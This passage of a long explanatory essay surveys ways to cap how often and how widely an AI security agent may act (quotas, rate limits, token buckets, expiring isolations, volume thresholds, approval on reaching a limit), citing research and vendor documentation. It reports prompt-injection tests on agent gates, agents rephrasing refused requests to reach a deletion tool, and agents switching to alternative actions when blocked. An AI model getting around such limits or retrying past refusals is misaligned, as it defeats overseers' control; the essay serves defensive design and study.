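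An agent might not need to delegate to get past the limit. AGENTCAP checks seven conditions before issuing a token, including whether the agent is trusted, whether the action suits its declared purpose and whether the agent holds any required earlier permission, but none of them limits how many tokens the agent can receive. Once the company's agent had used a token for 20 isolations, it could request another.

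In *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the company can set several limits on one grant: the number of uses, the amount per call, the total amount across calls and an expiry date. A refund tool might be limited to $200 per refund, $1,000 in total and ten refunds. If the gate can't determine the amount of a request, a grant with an amount limit doesn't cover it. Like Agenra, AGATE counts a request against the grant's limits before the tool runs.

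When a person approves a single request in AGATE, the approval lasts 30 minutes and covers three uses by default. It applies only to that exact request, so approval to isolate workstation 0417 doesn't cover 0418. AGATE also keeps a list of recent targets and requires another approval when the agent acts on the same one again. This adds a check on actions like payments, for which three uses seems generous. The list, like CapLease, catches repeats on one target but not isolations of many different workstations.

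| | Agenra | AGENTCAP | AGATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the limit is | In each grant, on two lists | In each token | In each grant or approval |
| What spends it | One effect | One call | One call, and optionally its amount |
| Total across all grants | None, unless one grant on the application's list covers every such effect | None | None |
| Evidence about the limit itself | Proofs, 51 revisions and tests of repeated sends | One scenario with a simpler gate for comparison | No test of a used-up grant |

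Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AGENTCAP against hidden instructions on two collections of agent tasks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. Across all 949 AgentDojo attacks, the success rate fell from 45.6% to 5.1% against GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero against GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, it fell from 23.2% to 8.6% against GPT-4o and from 12.0% to zero against GPT-5.4. The agents completed nearly as many legitimate tasks as without AGENTCAP. These results are strong, but they reflect all of AGENTCAP's checks together, so they don't show how much the budget contributed.

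Zhang and colleagues' tests provide even less evidence about quotas. In 12 scenarios with business tools, the gate recorded 11 refusals for lack of authorization when no tools had been permitted in advance, and five when 22 tools had been. It also refused something in six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, but because of checks on where data had come from. Zhang and colleagues list used-up grants and split requests among the cases they still need to test. They also ran AGATE on one platform, OpenCode, where it could only record violations, so the company could have learned from a quota there that the agent had gone past 20, but the quota would not have stopped the agent.

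### Letting costly actions spend more

A weighted quota lets a more harmful action use up more of the allowance, whereas a plain quota counts every use equally. Park and colleagues' example of a prepaid phone card works this way, since an expensive call uses up more of the balance than a cheap one of the same length. Under AGATE's limit on the total amount of payments, a larger payment likewise uses up more of the allowance.

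The company could give its agent 100 points between reviews. If *w* is the cost of an action and *n* is the number of times the agent takes it, the gate requires that

*w*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub> + … ≤ 100.

| Action | Points | Most the agent could take with 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| Block an address | 1 | 100 |
| Isolate a workstation | 5 | 20 |
| Disable an administrator's account | 20 | 5 |
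| Isolate a server that hosts virtual machines | 50 | 2 |

The agent could isolate one server and eight workstations and block ten addresses, which would use exactly 100 points. If each action had its own quota instead, the agent could reach all four limits in the last column before anyone reviewed its work. A single unweighted cap of 100 actions would let it isolate 100 servers.

The weights have to come from the company's own inventory of machines and accounts. If the agent supplied them, an attacker who had manipulated the agent could make it describe a server as a workstation and use five points instead of 50.

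Fixed weights are also accurate only if each repetition adds the same harm. The company has five administrators, and at 20 points each, the agent could disable all of their accounts within its allowance. The company could instead double the points for each further account, to 10, 20, 40 and 80. The first three would then use 70 points, and the fourth would exceed the allowance. A separate rule that the agent may disable at most three administrator accounts would set the same limit and be easier to explain, so weights probably work best for actions that can reasonably substitute for one another.

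Choosing the weights is partly guesswork. Nobody can measure exactly how many blocked addresses are as bad as one isolated server, and the number may be different on the last day of a financial quarter. The company should therefore check whether it could tolerate each of the worst combinations of actions its points allow.

### What the count leaves out

A quota limits how often an agent acts, whether or not the actions are right. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared AGENTCAP with a simpler gate that checked only budget and lifetime, in a scenario where hidden instructions led an agent to attempt malicious calls. AGENTCAP blocked all three malicious calls and let the agent finish its work. The simpler gate could not distinguish malicious calls from legitimate ones, and it admitted eight calls before its budget ran out.

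AGENTCAP also gives each agent a trust score, meant to reflect its behavior, that starts at 0.8. A refused request or an outcome that the surrounding software labels abnormal multiplies the score by 0.7, and after three of these in a row the agent loses all its permissions. Each normal outcome moves the score 1% of the remaining distance toward 1. The score helps only if something recognizes the agent's mistakes. If a bad detection rule made the company's agent isolate 300 healthy workstations and the software recorded each as a normal success, the agent's score would rise from 0.8 to about 0.99.

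Refused attempts generally don't use up a quota either. In one of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, the gate blocked a request because of the data it contained, and the agent then changed the arguments and reached a simulated tool for permanently deleting mail. If refusals carry no penalty, the agent can keep trying different wordings. AGENTCAP's trust score counts each refusal against the agent, although an agent working under a badly written policy will also lose trust this way.

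A quota also doesn't distinguish legitimate use from a fault. In an ordinary year, the company's agent isolates about two workstations a week, so it would reach a limit of 20 in about ten weeks. A bad detection rule could bring it to the same limit in a few minutes. In both cases, the gate blocks the next isolation.

How much protection the company has, and how much its agent can still do, then depends on when trouble starts. The agent can isolate 20 machines if a real outbreak begins the day after a review, but only two if it begins nine weeks later. More frequent reviews would reduce the difference. The gate has to record when each isolation happened, as well as the total, to distinguish isolations spread over ten weeks from the same number in one morning.

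## Limits on how fast and how widely an agent may act

Once the gate records the time of each isolation, the hypothetical company can set a rate limit, which caps the number of effects in a given period. In an ordinary year, the agent would almost never reach a limit of 10 isolations an hour, but a bad detection rule would make it reach that limit within minutes. The company can also set a volume threshold, which caps the number or share of machines that may be off the network at once.

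### Fixed and sliding windows

The phrase "10 an hour" doesn't specify when the hour starts. In *Rate limiting middleware in ASP.NET Core*, Kahbazi, Balliauw and Anderson describe the usual rate-limiting algorithms, which programmers mostly use to protect websites from overload. The simplest is the fixed window, in which the gate counts isolations, blocks any after the tenth, and resets the count to zero when the next hour begins.

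Because the count resets on the hour, the agent can isolate 10 workstations at 12:59 and 10 more at 13:00 without exceeding the limit for either hour. antirez's *Rate Limiting Patterns*, a guide for programmers who use the Redis database, describes the same flaw on websites, where a limit of 100 requests a minute permits 200 in two seconds. A website can usually absorb a brief doubling of traffic, but at the company, a security chief who approved 10 isolations an hour has in effect approved 20 within about a minute.

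A sliding window avoids this by covering the hour before each request. The exact version keeps a list of times and works as follows.

1. The gate deletes every time on the list that is more than an hour old.
2. It counts the times that remain.
3. If there are fewer than 10, it adds the current time and allows the isolation. Otherwise it refuses.

Cisco's security product allows other programs to make 8,000 requests in a rolling 60 minutes, a period that Cisco's *Rate Limits* describes as "not coordinated with clock time". Everyone in an organization shares the allowance, so one runaway script can use up all of their requests.

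Some software uses approximations that use fewer computing resources. Kahbazi and colleagues' version divides the window into segments and restores a whole segment's allowance at once. With an hour split into six segments, 10 isolations at 12:09 would free up 10 more at 13:00, only 51 minutes later. Upstash offers a method that treats requests in the previous window as evenly spread. If the agent made all 10 isolations at 12:59, such a gate would treat half of them as expired by 13:30 and allow five more. These approximations make sense for a website with millions of visitors, but a gate that has to store only 10 timestamps doesn't need them.

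### The token bucket

A token bucket sets separate limits on bursts and on the long-run rate. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a university textbook on computer networks, describes an imaginary bucket that gains *r* tokens an hour and holds at most *B*, with any excess lost. Each isolation takes one token, and if the bucket is empty, the agent has to wait for another.

With *B* = 5 and *r* = 2, the agent can isolate five workstations at 9:00 and a sixth at 9:30. If it then does nothing, the bucket is full again at noon. The bucket never holds more than five tokens, even after weeks of inactivity. Unlike a quota, it refills between reviews, so the agent doesn't run short when the last review was weeks ago.

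The most the agent can do in *t* hours follows from counting tokens. Every isolation uses a token that was either in the bucket at the start, when there were at most *B*, or arrived later, when there were at most *rt*. So the number of isolations *A*(*t*) satisfies

*A*(*t*) ≤ *B* + *rt*.

The company's bucket allows up to 5 + 2 × 24 = 53 isolations in a day. A sliding window limit of 48 a day would have the same long-run average but would let the agent make all 48 isolations in the first minute.

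The company can also require each isolation to pass two limits. In the textbook's arrangement, one bucket limits the peak rate, and a larger bucket that refills more slowly limits the average rate. For example, the company could combine a bucket of 5 that refills at 10 an hour with a bucket of 20 that refills at 20 a day. The agent could then make up to 15 isolations in the first hour, enough to respond to a small outbreak, but no more than 40 in the first day.

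### Why a rate limit does not cap the total

At 10 an hour, the agent can isolate all 4,000 workstations in 400 hours, or just under 17 days. The token bucket extends this to about 83 days, but the agent can still isolate every workstation. A rate limit slows a fault down to give people time to notice it, so its value depends on how long they take to notice.

| Time until somebody stops the agent | Fixed window, 10 an hour | Sliding window, 10 an hour | Token bucket, *B* = 5 and *r* = 2 |
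|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 hours | 60 | 50 | 15 |
| 24 hours | 250 | 240 | 53 |
| 64 hours, from Friday evening to Monday morning | 650 | 640 | 133 |

These are the most isolations each limit permits. The five-hour row is included because Microsoft's false alerts about leaked credentials lasted that long. An agent acting once a minute would have made 300 isolations in that time, and any of the three limits would have reduced that number considerably. However, a limit of 10 an hour would restrict an agent very little over an unattended weekend.

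The effect of a limit also depends on what happens to the requests that exceed it. The textbook distinguishes "shaping", which delays them, from "policing", which drops them. If a bad rule flags 300 healthy workstations and the gate delays the excess requests, the agent will isolate all 300 in a little over a day. Dropping the excess has the same result if the agent keeps resubmitting them. Microsoft says programs that exceed Defender's request limits should wait and submit the request again. That is sensible for a busy server, but an agent that follows this advice will retry after reaching the limit without triggering a review.

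### Isolations that expire

A rate limit caps the number of machines off the network at once if each isolation ends automatically. Suppose each isolation lasts four hours and the agent may isolate at most 10 workstations in any one-hour period. The workstations offline at 16:00 are those the agent isolated after 12:00, so no more than 40 can be offline at any time, or 1% of the company's workstations.

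Over *d* hours, an agent can act at most *r* × *d* times under a sliding window of *r* actions an hour, and at most *B* + *rd* times under a token bucket that holds *B* tokens and refills at *r* an hour. The company's bucket would keep at most 13 workstations offline. A fixed window of 10 an hour would allow 50, because a four-hour period can overlap five clock hours.

The rate limit and the four-hour expiry are both necessary. Without the rate limit, the agent could isolate all 4,000 workstations at once for four hours, and without the expiry, isolated workstations would accumulate until somebody released them.

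Expiry also limits the harm to each employee when nobody reviews the isolation, but the timer runs out whether or not the machine is clean. If the agent can renew an isolation, the renewal has to count toward the limit, or the cap of 40 no longer holds. During a real outbreak, keeping 40 infected workstations offline takes 10 renewals an hour, which uses the agent's entire allowance and prevents it from isolating a forty-first. An analyst who has confirmed the infections should therefore be able to extend the isolations without using the agent's allowance.

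The cap also works only if isolation starts when the agent orders it. Orders for closed laptops can wait for days, as with Defender's retries, so an agent that orders 10 isolations an hour over a 48-hour weekend could disconnect 480 laptops on Monday morning. The company can prevent this by making pending orders expire after an hour or two.

Several products let blocks or isolation expire. Check Point's *Isolate Endpoint Device* has a setting for how long the machine stays isolated. Juniper's *Configuration for Infected Hosts* gives another reason to limit how long an address stays blocked. Networks often reassign addresses, so a block that outlasts the assignment may affect a different machine.

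### What security products let customers set

Cortex XDR, a competitor of Defender, can cap how often automatic rules repeat an action. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Automation settings*, an administrator sets the cap by filling in the two blanks in "isolate endpoint on up to _ endpoints in _ hour/s". Separate settings of the same form cover running scripts, ending the chain of processes behind an alert, and collecting forensic evidence. Only administrators can change these settings, and an action has no cap if its setting is off.

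This setting is close to what the company needs. It counts machines instead of calls, sets a separate limit for each action, and covers scripts, which are hard to restrict in other ways. But Palo Alto Networks says it is meant to prevent too many machines from being isolated "at the same time", while it actually limits how many the rules isolate per period. At 10 an hour, 100 machines could be isolated after 10 hours if nobody released any. The manual doesn't specify whether the hours are fixed or sliding, or whether the software delays or drops actions over the limit.

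The settings apply to rules that respond to alerts, so the company can't assume that they cover an AI agent that orders isolations by another route. Palo Alto Networks' *Create an automation rule* describes a newer product, Cortex XSIAM, in which a rule can start an AI agent, a feature still in preview. A limit on parallel agent conversations may delay some of them, but all eventually run. Actions marked as sensitive can require a person's approval. The instructions include no cap on how many machines the agents may affect.

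Vectra AI's Detect product isolates machines through other companies' software, including Defender. According to the company's *Host Lockdown (EDR)*, Detect does this automatically when a machine's scores for privilege, threat and certainty all pass thresholds that the customer sets. The isolation ends after a period the customer chooses, from 1 to 72 hours. An analyst who isolates a machine by hand can choose a period from 1 to 24 hours.

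Vectra documents no cap on the number of machines Detect can isolate. Higher thresholds make each isolation more likely to be right, but Detect applies them to each machine separately. If a faulty detector raises the scores of 300 healthy machines above the thresholds, all 300 qualify for isolation. The timer then limits how long they stay offline, at least if their scores have fallen by the time it runs out. Detect doesn't notify the people using the machines, but it can notify administrators of each isolation, and they might notice the large number of messages.

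Other vendors publish limits that mainly protect their own systems. Cisco's *Automation Rules* lets events trigger each rule's automated workflows up to 25 times a minute, with any excess carried over to the next minute. All such rules together are limited to 5,000 triggers a day, and Cisco rejects any beyond that. Cisco says it does this to preserve resources and the platform's performance. Its page for developers gives 10 a minute instead of 25, with the same daily limit. Even at 10 a minute, a rule that isolated one machine each time could isolate all 4,000 workstations in under seven hours.

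The listed limits for CrowdStrike's *Fusion SOAR* include a maximum of 100,000 loop iterations in a workflow and limits on data and logs, but no maximum number of machines to isolate. Expel, which monitors networks for other companies, lets customers list which machines it may or may not contain automatically. This list determines which machines are at risk, but doesn't set a maximum number that Expel can contain. Any of these companies may document a cap elsewhere or set one on request, but a customer shouldn't assume there is one.

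### Limits on a share of the fleet

A volume threshold limits how many machines can be offline at once, regardless of how quickly the agent isolated them. To enforce a threshold of 40, the gate adds the number of workstations currently isolated to the number of isolation orders still pending, and allows another isolation only if the total is below 40. When an analyst releases a machine, the total drops by one and the agent can isolate one more.

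A concurrency limit caps how many requests run at the same moment. Trellix's *Setting concurrent host limits*, for example, describes a default limit of 500 simultaneous tasks, such as searches and software upgrades. Kahbazi and colleagues note that a concurrency limit doesn't cap the number of requests over time. It would be a poor substitute for a rate limit here, because an isolation request may finish in seconds while the workstation stays offline for hours.

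Software that manages employees' accounts commonly uses thresholds set as a share of the total. It copies changes from a staff directory, so an error there can remove many people's access at once. SailPoint's *Identity processing threshold in IdentityIQ 8.2* gives the example of a change in the personnel database that accidentally marks a whole department as "terminated". The threshold, either a number or a percentage, stops the software before it processes hundreds of departures.

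Okta's *Import safeguards* describes a similar protection that is on by default. It stops an import that would remove more than the permitted share of users, normally 20%, from their applications. An administrator then decides whether to resume or cancel the import, as Okta's *Resolve import safeguard warnings on the Import Monitoring dashboard* explains. Omada's competing product also suspends the import and asks the system's owner, but its threshold is off until a customer sets one.

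These thresholds also stop legitimate work. In *high user amount offboarding help*, a customer, 9up76, reported that Okta had paused every import because one would have removed 120 of 173 application assignments (69.4%). The customer wanted to disable accounts, and between 20 and 40 people's accounts were still waiting to be disabled. The reply on Okta's forum suggested temporarily turning the safeguard off. That would let the import through but leave nothing to catch an error in it, so approving the one import would have been safer.

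Okta could calculate the 69.4% before removing anyone because an import arrives as a complete batch. A security agent usually isolates machines one at a time, so a threshold on isolated machines takes effect only after the agent has isolated that many.

The company also has to choose which group each percentage applies to. One percent of all workstations is 40, but if those 40 are all in the call center, the call center loses two thirds of its 60 machines. A separate threshold of 25% for the call center would limit the loss there to 15. Percentages work badly for very small groups, since 10% of five administrators is half an account. Okta's standard safeguards apply only to populations of at least about 100 users or assignments, so they would not have helped in a network like Enriquez's, with its 18 identities. For groups this small, the company should set a fixed number instead of a percentage.

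### How Kubernetes responds when most machines look broken

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, treats a very high number of failures as a sign that its diagnosis may be wrong. Kubernetes' *Nodes* describes a node controller that checks the machines every five seconds. If a machine stops reporting, the controller normally waits five minutes and then starts evicting that machine's programs so that they can run elsewhere. Like isolation, this automatic action relies on a judgment that may be wrong, because the machine could be broken or could merely have lost contact with the controller.

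The controller treats each zone separately. A zone is a group of machines that can fail together, such as one data center. By default, the controller changes its pace when at least 55% of the machines in a zone look unhealthy.

| Machines that look unhealthy | Clusters of more than 50 machines | Clusters of 50 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 55% of a zone | One machine every 10 seconds | One machine every 10 seconds |
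| At least 55% of a zone, but not all | One machine every 100 seconds | No evictions |
| All of one zone, while other zones work | One machine every 10 seconds | One machine every 10 seconds |
| All machines in every zone | No evictions | No evictions |

When everything appears to have failed, the controller assumes that the fault is in its own connection. In the third row, the pace goes back up when a zone gets worse because healthy zones can take over the work, which is why people spread machines across zones. Amazon's managed version seems more cautious. According to AWS's *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections*, it appears to raise the cluster size threshold from 50 to 100,000, which would stop evictions in the second row for practically every customer.

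The controller counts machines that look unhealthy, not evictions it has already made. The company's gate could likewise count the workstations the agent has flagged as compromised. If 300 flags arrived together, the gate could then hold every isolation, including the first, whereas a limit based on completed isolations could take effect only after at least one workstation had been isolated. The company would need a threshold much lower than 55%, which would be 2,200 of its workstations.

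The comparison is imperfect because a security agent faces an opponent. Ransomware that spreads through Group Policy could also make hundreds of workstations look compromised within minutes, and it would do more damage the longer the agent waited, so slowing the agent is easier to justify than stopping it. Kubernetes' zones also have no obvious equivalent. Apparent infections in a single office could mean that an attacker is spreading there or that the office uses a program that a bad rule mistakes for malware.

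Grouping flags by the detection rule behind them seems more useful. Trellix's endpoint security product does this when it automatically collects evidence from machines. Trellix's *Configure automatic triage throttling settings* says the limits are for a "widespread compromise or false positive" that produces too many requests. By default, the product makes at most 5,000 automatic collections in six hours and one per machine every 30 minutes. For one family of detections, it also allows only 20 collections per triggering condition in 12 hours. A faulty condition can use up its own 20 while other conditions continue to trigger collections.

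Trellix's limits apply to gathering evidence, not to isolation, but the company could limit isolations in the same way. A more drastic option is to switch off the rule. Micro Focus' *Automatically Disabled Rules* describes software that does this once a rule fires more than 1,000 times a minute for the same combination of values. That threshold is far too high to catch 300 mistaken isolations, though customers can change it.

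### Which faults get through

The table shows how these limits differ when applied to the same faults. In every case, all isolations are mistakes, nobody intervenes, and the agent repeats each refused request until the gate allows it. Each figure is the highest number of workstations offline at the same time.

| Limit | 300 false alarms in ten minutes | One false alarm an hour for four weeks | False alarms on all 60 call-center machines |
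|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window, 10 an hour | 300, after a little over a day | 672 | 60, after five hours |
| Token bucket, *B* = 5 and *r* = 2 | 300, after about six days | 672 | 60, after about a day |
| Sliding window, 10 an hour, with four-hour expiry | 40 | 4 | 40 |
| Volume threshold of 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Volume threshold of 15 in the call center only | 300 | Up to 672 | 15 |
| Stop once the agent has flagged 80 machines within an hour | 80 | 672 | 60 |
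| Quota of 20 between reviews | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A fault that causes one mistake an hour is too slow to trigger either rate limit or the limit on flagged machines. A volume threshold catches it after 40 hours, and the quota after 20.

Because each isolation expires, the slow fault keeps only four machines offline at once, but over four weeks 672 employees each lose four hours of network access. The number offline never becomes unusual enough to make anyone look for the cause, so the company would also need to count isolations over the whole month.

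The quota works best against the 300 false alarms, but it would also halt the agent after 20 correct isolations in a real outbreak. A volume threshold would also halt a correct response, while a rate limit would only slow it. None of these limits prevents the agent from wrongly isolating a single server that hosts 60 virtual machines, unless the gate counts that server as 60 machines.

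## Choosing the limit and deciding what happens when it is reached

A low limit leaves infected machines connected during a real outbreak, and a high one lets a fault spread. A low limit does little harm if an analyst responds within two minutes of the agent reaching it, but a great deal if she responds the next morning. The company should therefore choose the limit together with what happens when the agent reaches it.

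### What speed is worth

Microsoft's timeline of the attack on QNET shows 128 seconds between alert and isolation. Defender took 102 seconds to correlate the alerts and choose a response, 14 to start the isolation and 12 to complete it. The attacker's program was already running when the alerts fired. After the isolation, the program could no longer contact the attacker's server, and Defender recorded no further malicious activity.

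This is a vendor's account of its product's success, with a quotation from a satisfied customer. Microsoft argues that waiting for a person could have let the attacker steal credentials and gain lasting access. That is plausible, but the attacker had shown no signs of spreading before the isolation, so nobody can tell how much worse a ten-minute response would have been.

QNET needed only one isolation, which any sensible cap would have allowed. The case supports letting the agent act before a person approves, but a cap delays action only on the machines beyond it. Suppose 33 infected workstations are waiting for approval and each infects another every half hour. About 47 workstations will be infected if an analyst answers after 15 minutes, and 528 if the answer takes two hours. The rate is invented, and many attacks spread more slowly or not at all. Still, the company should measure how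 long its analysts take to answer, including at night, before it chooses a limit.

### A cap of seven an hour

The hypothetical company's agent isolates about two workstations a week, too few to show how a cap affects normal work. Suppose instead that a multinational's agent isolates two an hour on average, all of them correctly. If the isolations happen independently and at a steady rate, the number *N* in an hour follows a Poisson distribution:

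*P*(*N* = *k*) = *e*<sup>−2</sup> 2<sup>*k*</sup> / *k*!

The probabilities for zero to seven isolations add up to 99.89%, so eight or more occur in about 0.11% of hours. A cap of seven an hour would interrupt normal work roughly once every 38 days. If an outbreak infected 40 machines within an hour, the same cap would leave 33 of them waiting.

| Cap per hour | How often normal work exceeds it | Infected machines left waiting in an outbreak of 40 | Healthy machines isolated in the first hour of a large fault |
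|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Every 2.5 days | 35 | 5 |
| 7 | Every 38 days | 33 | 7 |
| 10 | Every 14 years | 30 | 10 |
| 20 | Practically never | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | Practically never | 0 | 40 |

Above a cap of about 10, normal work has little effect on the choice of limit. Raising the cap by one lets the agent isolate one more machine without review, either an infected one in an outbreak or a healthy one in a fault.

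These figures depend on counting by clock hours. With a sliding window, the gate would refuse a normal request about once in six days, because a busy spell can straddle two clock hours. (Telephone engineers use the same calculation for a switchboard with seven lines and calls that last an hour.)

They also depend on the steady rate, which is unrealistic. If 40 of the 48 daily isolations fell within eight working hours, they would average five an hour, and normal work would exceed a cap of seven about once a day. The multinational would need a cap of 12 during working hours to reduce that to about once every two months.

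The same arithmetic is of little use to the original company, which has two isolations a week. If those isolations were independent, normal work would exceed even a cap of two an hour less than once in a century. They aren't entirely independent, since one phishing email can infect three people, and the company can't tell from a record of quiet weeks how many isolations it will need on a bad day.

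### What the count cannot tell apart

If the multinational's agent requests an eighth isolation, the most likely explanation is a busy hour, but a busy hour almost certainly can't explain 40 requests. The gate should therefore show the analyst how many requests are waiting as well as that the agent has reached its cap. The analyst still can't tell from the number whether the requests come from a real outbreak or from a single error that triggered them all.

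The company has to choose a cap without knowing which of the two it will face. Let *q* be the chance that an unusual run of requests is a real outbreak, *H* the harm of leaving one infected machine connected until the review, and *W* the harm of isolating one healthy machine until the review. Raising the cap by one is worthwhile if

*qH* > (1 − *q*)*W*.

Suppose outbreaks and faults are equally likely and an infected machine does ten times as much harm as a wrong isolation. The company should then raise the cap by one. If *q*, *H* and *W* stay the same, it should keep raising the cap forever. A finite cap above zero makes sense only if something changes as the count rises. For example, *W*, the harm from a wrong isolation, increases because a call center can spare its fifth workstation more easily than its fiftieth.

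The limit depends largely on how much disruption the company can tolerate, which its security staff can't decide alone. Slankamenac told Gibson that a company's leaders need to specify which processes must run without interruption.

The comparison also suggests a higher cap at night, even though normal work would allow a lower one. An infected machine does more harm at night because the analyst takes longer to respond, while a wrongly isolated workstation does less because its user is asleep. This doesn't apply to servers that run overnight.

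### A defender with a fixed number of actions

Hammar and Stadler (2021), in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, studied when a defender with a fixed number of actions should use each one. The defender can't see the attacker, so every 30 seconds it uses counts of severe alerts, lesser alerts and login attempts to update *b*, the probability that an intrusion is under way. It then takes its next action or waits. On their test network of 31 devices, the actions were revoking users' certificates, blocking suspicious addresses and finally blocking all outside traffic.

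Each period of normal service earns the defender a small reward, an intrusion costs it something in every period, and acting during an intrusion earns a larger reward. Hammar and Stadler proved that the best policy has a separate threshold for each number of actions remaining. With *l* actions left, the defender should act once *b* reaches *α*<sub>*l*</sub>, and

*α*<sub>1</sub> ≥ *α*<sub>2</sub> ≥ … ≥ *α*<sub>*L*</sub>,

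where *L* is the number it started with. The defender therefore needs at least as much evidence for each later action as for the one before. This makes sense in the model because the last action shuts down the service, so a mistake there costs the most. The proof assumes, roughly, that higher alert counts always point more strongly to an intrusion.

In tests, policies that a program learned this way stopped nearly all intrusions and seldom acted before one began. They also did better than a policy with the same threshold for every action. However, the attackers in these tests followed fixed scripts.

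The company could adopt the principle by letting its agent isolate the first workstation at 90% confidence but requiring 99% for the nineteenth. That wouldn't help against a bad rule that assigns 99.9% confidence to every healthy machine. The model also doesn't determine how large the allowance should be, because Hammar and Stadler fix the number of actions in advance. Their actions are escalating steps rather than repetitions of one step, and each simulated attack ends when the defender takes the last one. The model therefore doesn't cover the situation the company worries about, in which the allowance is gone and the attacker is still on the network.

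*Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) later replaced the scripted attacker with one that chooses when to start and when to withdraw. This attacker can see everything the defender sees and knows how many actions the defender has left. The defender has seven actions, ordered from the least disruptive to a complete block. When the defender plays its best response to a given attacker, the thresholds still rise as actions run out. Hammar and Stadler suggest that the same method could determine when to alert a human operator.

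Even this attacker can't raise false alarms, because the alerts in the model depend only on whether an intrusion is under way.

*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) gives a language model more freedom. The model reads logs and alerts, simulates different sequences of actions and chooses one. It could consider how much of its allowance remains when it plans, but a gate would still have to enforce the limit.

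### Four responses at the limit

When the agent reaches its limit, the company can have it stop, wait for approval, switch to a milder action, or continue while alerting someone. The table compares these options for a cap of seven.

| At the limit, the agent will | In an outbreak of 40 | In a fault | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 33 infected machines stay connected until the next scheduled review | Seven healthy machines are offline | Actions nobody can undo, such as wiping a laptop |
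| Wait for approval | The 33 stay connected until an analyst answers | Seven are offline, unless the analyst wrongly approves more | Hours when somebody is on call |
| Switch to a milder action | The attacker can do less with the 33 | Seven are offline, and the rest lose some functions | Attacks that the milder action can slow |
| Continue and alert | The agent isolates all 40 | Every flagged machine goes offline until somebody intervenes | Easily reversed actions on machines the company can spare |

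One milder action is selective isolation, in which Defender disconnects a machine from everything except the services the customer has chosen. Another is to block the attacker's server for the whole company, which could cut off the attacker's control of all 33 machines at once if they all contact the same address. A milder action still needs its own limit, because a bad rule could otherwise partly disable all 4,000 workstations.

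If the agent continues after alerting someone, the limit is only an alarm. An alarm is still useful when it is set below a firmer limit. For example, the company could alert an analyst after seven isolations and require her approval after 20. That would give her some time to investigate before the agent has to wait for her.

If nobody replies within 15 minutes at night, the company could let the agent isolate 10 more workstations for up to four hours each. The agent would first need evidence other than the rule that flagged them, such as a program seen encrypting files on the machine itself. Without that evidence, the agent would keep waiting while the system called the next person on the list. A bad rule alone therefore couldn't cause the extra 10 isolations, although a second fault might.

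Agents look for alternatives when they can't do what they planned. In coding tests reported in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a service blocked agents from publishing to a production system because someone had revoked the approval. In 11 of 12 cases, the agents published to a test system instead, which their instructions permitted as a fallback. A security agent that can't isolate a workstation might similarly disable the user's account. This is helpful if the company planned for it, but otherwise the agent is getting around the limit.

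A person may not be able to tell which of these is happening. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, refused several requests from an agent, which then continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the boundary. When the gate refuses an isolation, it should list the alternatives the agent may use.

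### Attackers who use up the allowance

An attacker who knows about the cap might provoke false alarms so that the agent reaches the cap by acting on healthy machines before the real attack begins. Enriquez's test showed that simulated intrusions can trigger an automatic defense on a large scale. A cap limits the damage from false alarms, but once the agent reaches it, the agent can't respond to the real attack without help.

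The tactic is also risky for the attacker if reaching the limit alerts an analyst, because the attack may depend on secrecy. It is therefore most dangerous to the defender when nobody answers the alert.

Dividing the allowance into separate reserves makes it harder to exhaust. The company could let the agent isolate seven workstations on the evidence of a single detector, and keep five more isolations for machines that two independent sources identify as infected. An attacker who can imitate only one kind of evidence could then use up only the first seven. Analysts need a reserve too, so that their isolations never fail because the agent has used up a company-wide limit. The design should not depend on keeping these numbers secret, because an attacker may learn them, as Hammar and Stadler assume in their later model.

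Reserves make interruptions more common because one reserve can run out while another is unused. Suppose the multinational's two normal isolations an hour are split evenly between two regions, and caps of four and three replace the shared cap of seven. Normal work would then exceed one of the caps about every 44 hours instead of every 38 days. A cap of five for each region would lengthen the interval to about 35 days, but a fault that affected both regions could then isolate 10 healthy machines an hour instead of seven.

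### How carefully people review

If an agent that reaches its limit needs human approval to continue, the safeguard depends on people examining what they approve. Studies of AI agents, mostly agents that write code or handle files, give reasons to doubt that people do this.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. From the earliest tenth of their reviews to the latest, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Habit would produce this pattern, but better code could also explain some of it. The figures don't show how many approvals were mistaken.

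Before a user study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of the 16 participants reported reading permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not explained what the command would do; some reports involved both. These reports cover only cases of harm, so they can't show how often approval works.

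With a lower cap, an analyst sees more pointless prompts. At five an hour, the multinational's normal work would interrupt her about 145 times a year. If the agent also had one outbreak and one fault a year, roughly one interruption in 70 would matter. At seven an hour, normal work would cause about 10 interruptions a year, and one in six would matter. She could easily get used to clicking "approve" without checking under the lower cap, even though it looks stricter.

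#### An experiment with four kinds of prompt

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a better prompt helps. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file's name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

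Eighty volunteers each saw one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's rules. This gave 960 decisions in total.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
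| Those details, the user's original rule and a log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
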